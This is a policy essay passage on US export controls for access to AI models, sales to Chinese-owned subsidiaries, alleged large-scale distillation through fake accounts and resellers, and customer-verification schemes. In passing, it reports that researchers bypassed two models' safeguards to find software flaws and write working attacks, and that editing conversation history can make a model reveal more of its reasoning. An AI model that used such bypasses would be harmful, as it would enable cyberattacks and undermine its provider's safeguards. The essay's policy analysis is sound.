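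On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to public reporting cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a warning from an American company prompted the order. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

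The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

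Every customer lost access to Fable on the day of the order, which worked faster than any sanction on a surveillance firm has. Hikvision's installed cameras, for example, kept recording after each new listing. Officials wanted to keep a dangerous ability from foreign military-intelligence services, but the order also took it from American companies because the provider had no reliable way of knowing its users' nationality.

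The legal basis was weak. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown describes the new interpretation as novel. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national.

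Commerce's best argument is probably that if a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, a technique called distillation, then answering the questions might amount to handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points to a precedent in Commerce's own rules on ordinary software that weakens this argument. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. Copying a model through its answers is a similar case.

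An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote, and the firm sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. Without a clear law, a Chinese company on the Entity List may still be able to pay to use an American model.

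### Sales to Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI and Google confirmed in 2026 that they supply advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. The sales are legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The list doesn't forbid them, and no general rule stops companies headquartered in China from using American models.

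The subsidiaries resemble the unlisted companies through which SenseTime reportedly bought chips, but no one here needed to hide anything. The chip rules have become much stricter about ownership. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. Alibaba's Singapore arm therefore needs a licence to buy an advanced Nvidia processor, but it can pay to use a model that runs on thousands of them.

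OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but allows some Chinese-owned customers in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times. Google offers its tools in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and concedes that a determined user can get around geographical limits. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and the foreign businesses they own.

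OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a company that can read its customers' requests can catch abuse. OpenAI did so when it banned users who were working on surveillance tools for Chinese authorities. But a customer who is turned away may download an open-weight model instead, and nobody monitors how that model is used. OpenAI also suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation and reported them to the American government. By the time a provider notices distillation, however, it has already supplied answers that can be used to train another model.

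Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep determined users out either. The company told Congress it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. A ban based on ownership still forces a Chinese company to lie about who it is, which gives the provider and the government a clearer case against it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to keep the most advanced models from Chinese companies wherever they log in.

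### Distillation by six Chinese companies

The NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The news site CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development.

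The companies allegedly relied on resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the origin of the requests they pass to American providers. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American AI.

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded rather differently. Foreign-ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, Xinhua's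 *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports.

The commerce ministry's defence of distillation has some merit. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that the technique is not illegal. The American complaint is about fake accounts, breaches of terms of service and the scale of the distillation. The ministry did not specifically deny these in the response Xinhua reported.

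Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese rivals. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by the news site MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers had trained specialised systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much it has improved any one company's best model.

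A rough calculation helps to judge the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Suppose that each of the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens. The total is then about 29 billion tokens, only 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At six operations per token for each parameter used, training a model of V3's size on them would take:

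6 × 37 billion × 28.8 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 operations

A hundred A100s could do that in about six days, so chip controls barely affect the copying itself. But the developer first needs a capable model to improve, and V3's original training took roughly 500 times as much computation. Distillation is a small supplement by volume, but it may still matter a great deal, because a model learns more from a good worked answer than from an average web page, and Anthropic's own results show how much a model can gain in the later stages of training.

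Providers also find the copying hard to spot because the exchanges average only about 1,150 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few months. According to Just Security, Anthropic had attributed another 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, made through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account. Each account can look normal, so the provider has to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

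### Whether providers can stop the copying

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued for technical defences in an April 2026 memo. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Kratsios also argued that companies relying on distillation might not keep up as American developers got better at preventing it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

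The first reported sign that he may be right came in November. According to one unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed the release date it had planned that month for its new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Large models are often late for other reasons, and Z.AI released a smaller one, GLM-5.4, in the same week as the report. Still, a delay at a named company is more direct evidence than anyone has produced for the effect of the 2019 listings on SenseTime.

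Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from altering a conversation's history, because doing so can get a model to reveal more of its reasoning. Such measures also hinder honest developers who edit conversation histories, for example to shorten them.

In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against copying American models, and the Commerce Department to add the Chinese laboratories involved to the Entity List. Hansen argues that these measures would give American developers more time to make their models safe. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Zhou found that Commerce had not listed anyone for distillation by mid-October.

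Z.AI's record casts doubt on whether listing would help much. Commerce put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged support for China's military. If the report about GLM-5.5 is correct, the company still depended on American models' answers almost two years later. The listing restricted what suppliers could ship to it, but distillation requires only an internet connection and an account in somebody else's name. Listing the other laboratories could still frighten off investors and foreign partners, as it did with the surveillance firms, but the providers' own defences seem to have done more to stop the copying.

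### Checking customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power verify who their big customers are, as banks must before opening an account. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

The scheme suits rented compute because large training runs are few and expensive. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate how many operations a customer has run without looking at the customer's data. They can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. Egan and Heim therefore preferred checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they feared would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity.

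Washington has since adopted parts of the idea. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, the Chinese buyer must check its own customers and keep blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). This leaves much of the checking to companies under Beijing's authority, some of which may want to serve blacklisted customers. The November rule on rented chips puts more of the burden on exporters and foreign data centres, which must know who ultimately owns the customer.

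Customer checks work less well for access to models than for chip rental. Training a leading model requires renting thousands of chips, so providers can set a high threshold that covers the companies doing it and almost no one else. But a company distilling a model can divide its requests among 25,000 accounts. If providers had to verify every customer who sent more than 10,000 requests, the accounts attributed to Alibaba would have averaged about a ninth of that limit. A limit low enough to include them would also include many ordinary developers.

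Resellers make the problem worse. A reseller, or "transfer station", can pass an identity check with genuine documents and then sell access to anyone, so the provider would also have to make its resellers check their customers. Requiring a passport or company registration for each account would make fake accounts more expensive, but people already sell such documents to criminals who want bank accounts.

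These controls mostly burden legitimate users. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. If they did, a multinational company would have to know the citizenship of every employee who uses a model, including those who use it through other software. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons not to give an AI company their passports, particularly if hackers or a government could obtain the records. To detect distillation, providers also have to examine what customers ask, which is more intrusive than counting chip-hours.

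Strict checks may also drive customers away. A small business that has to wait a week for approval can download a Chinese open-weight model in an hour, and the House committee found that many already prefer these models for their price. Providers could lose fewer customers by asking for proof of identity and ownership only from resellers, high-volume customers and users of the most dangerous abilities, such as writing cyberattacks. If Anthropic had had such a system in June, it might have been able to keep Fable running for most Americans.
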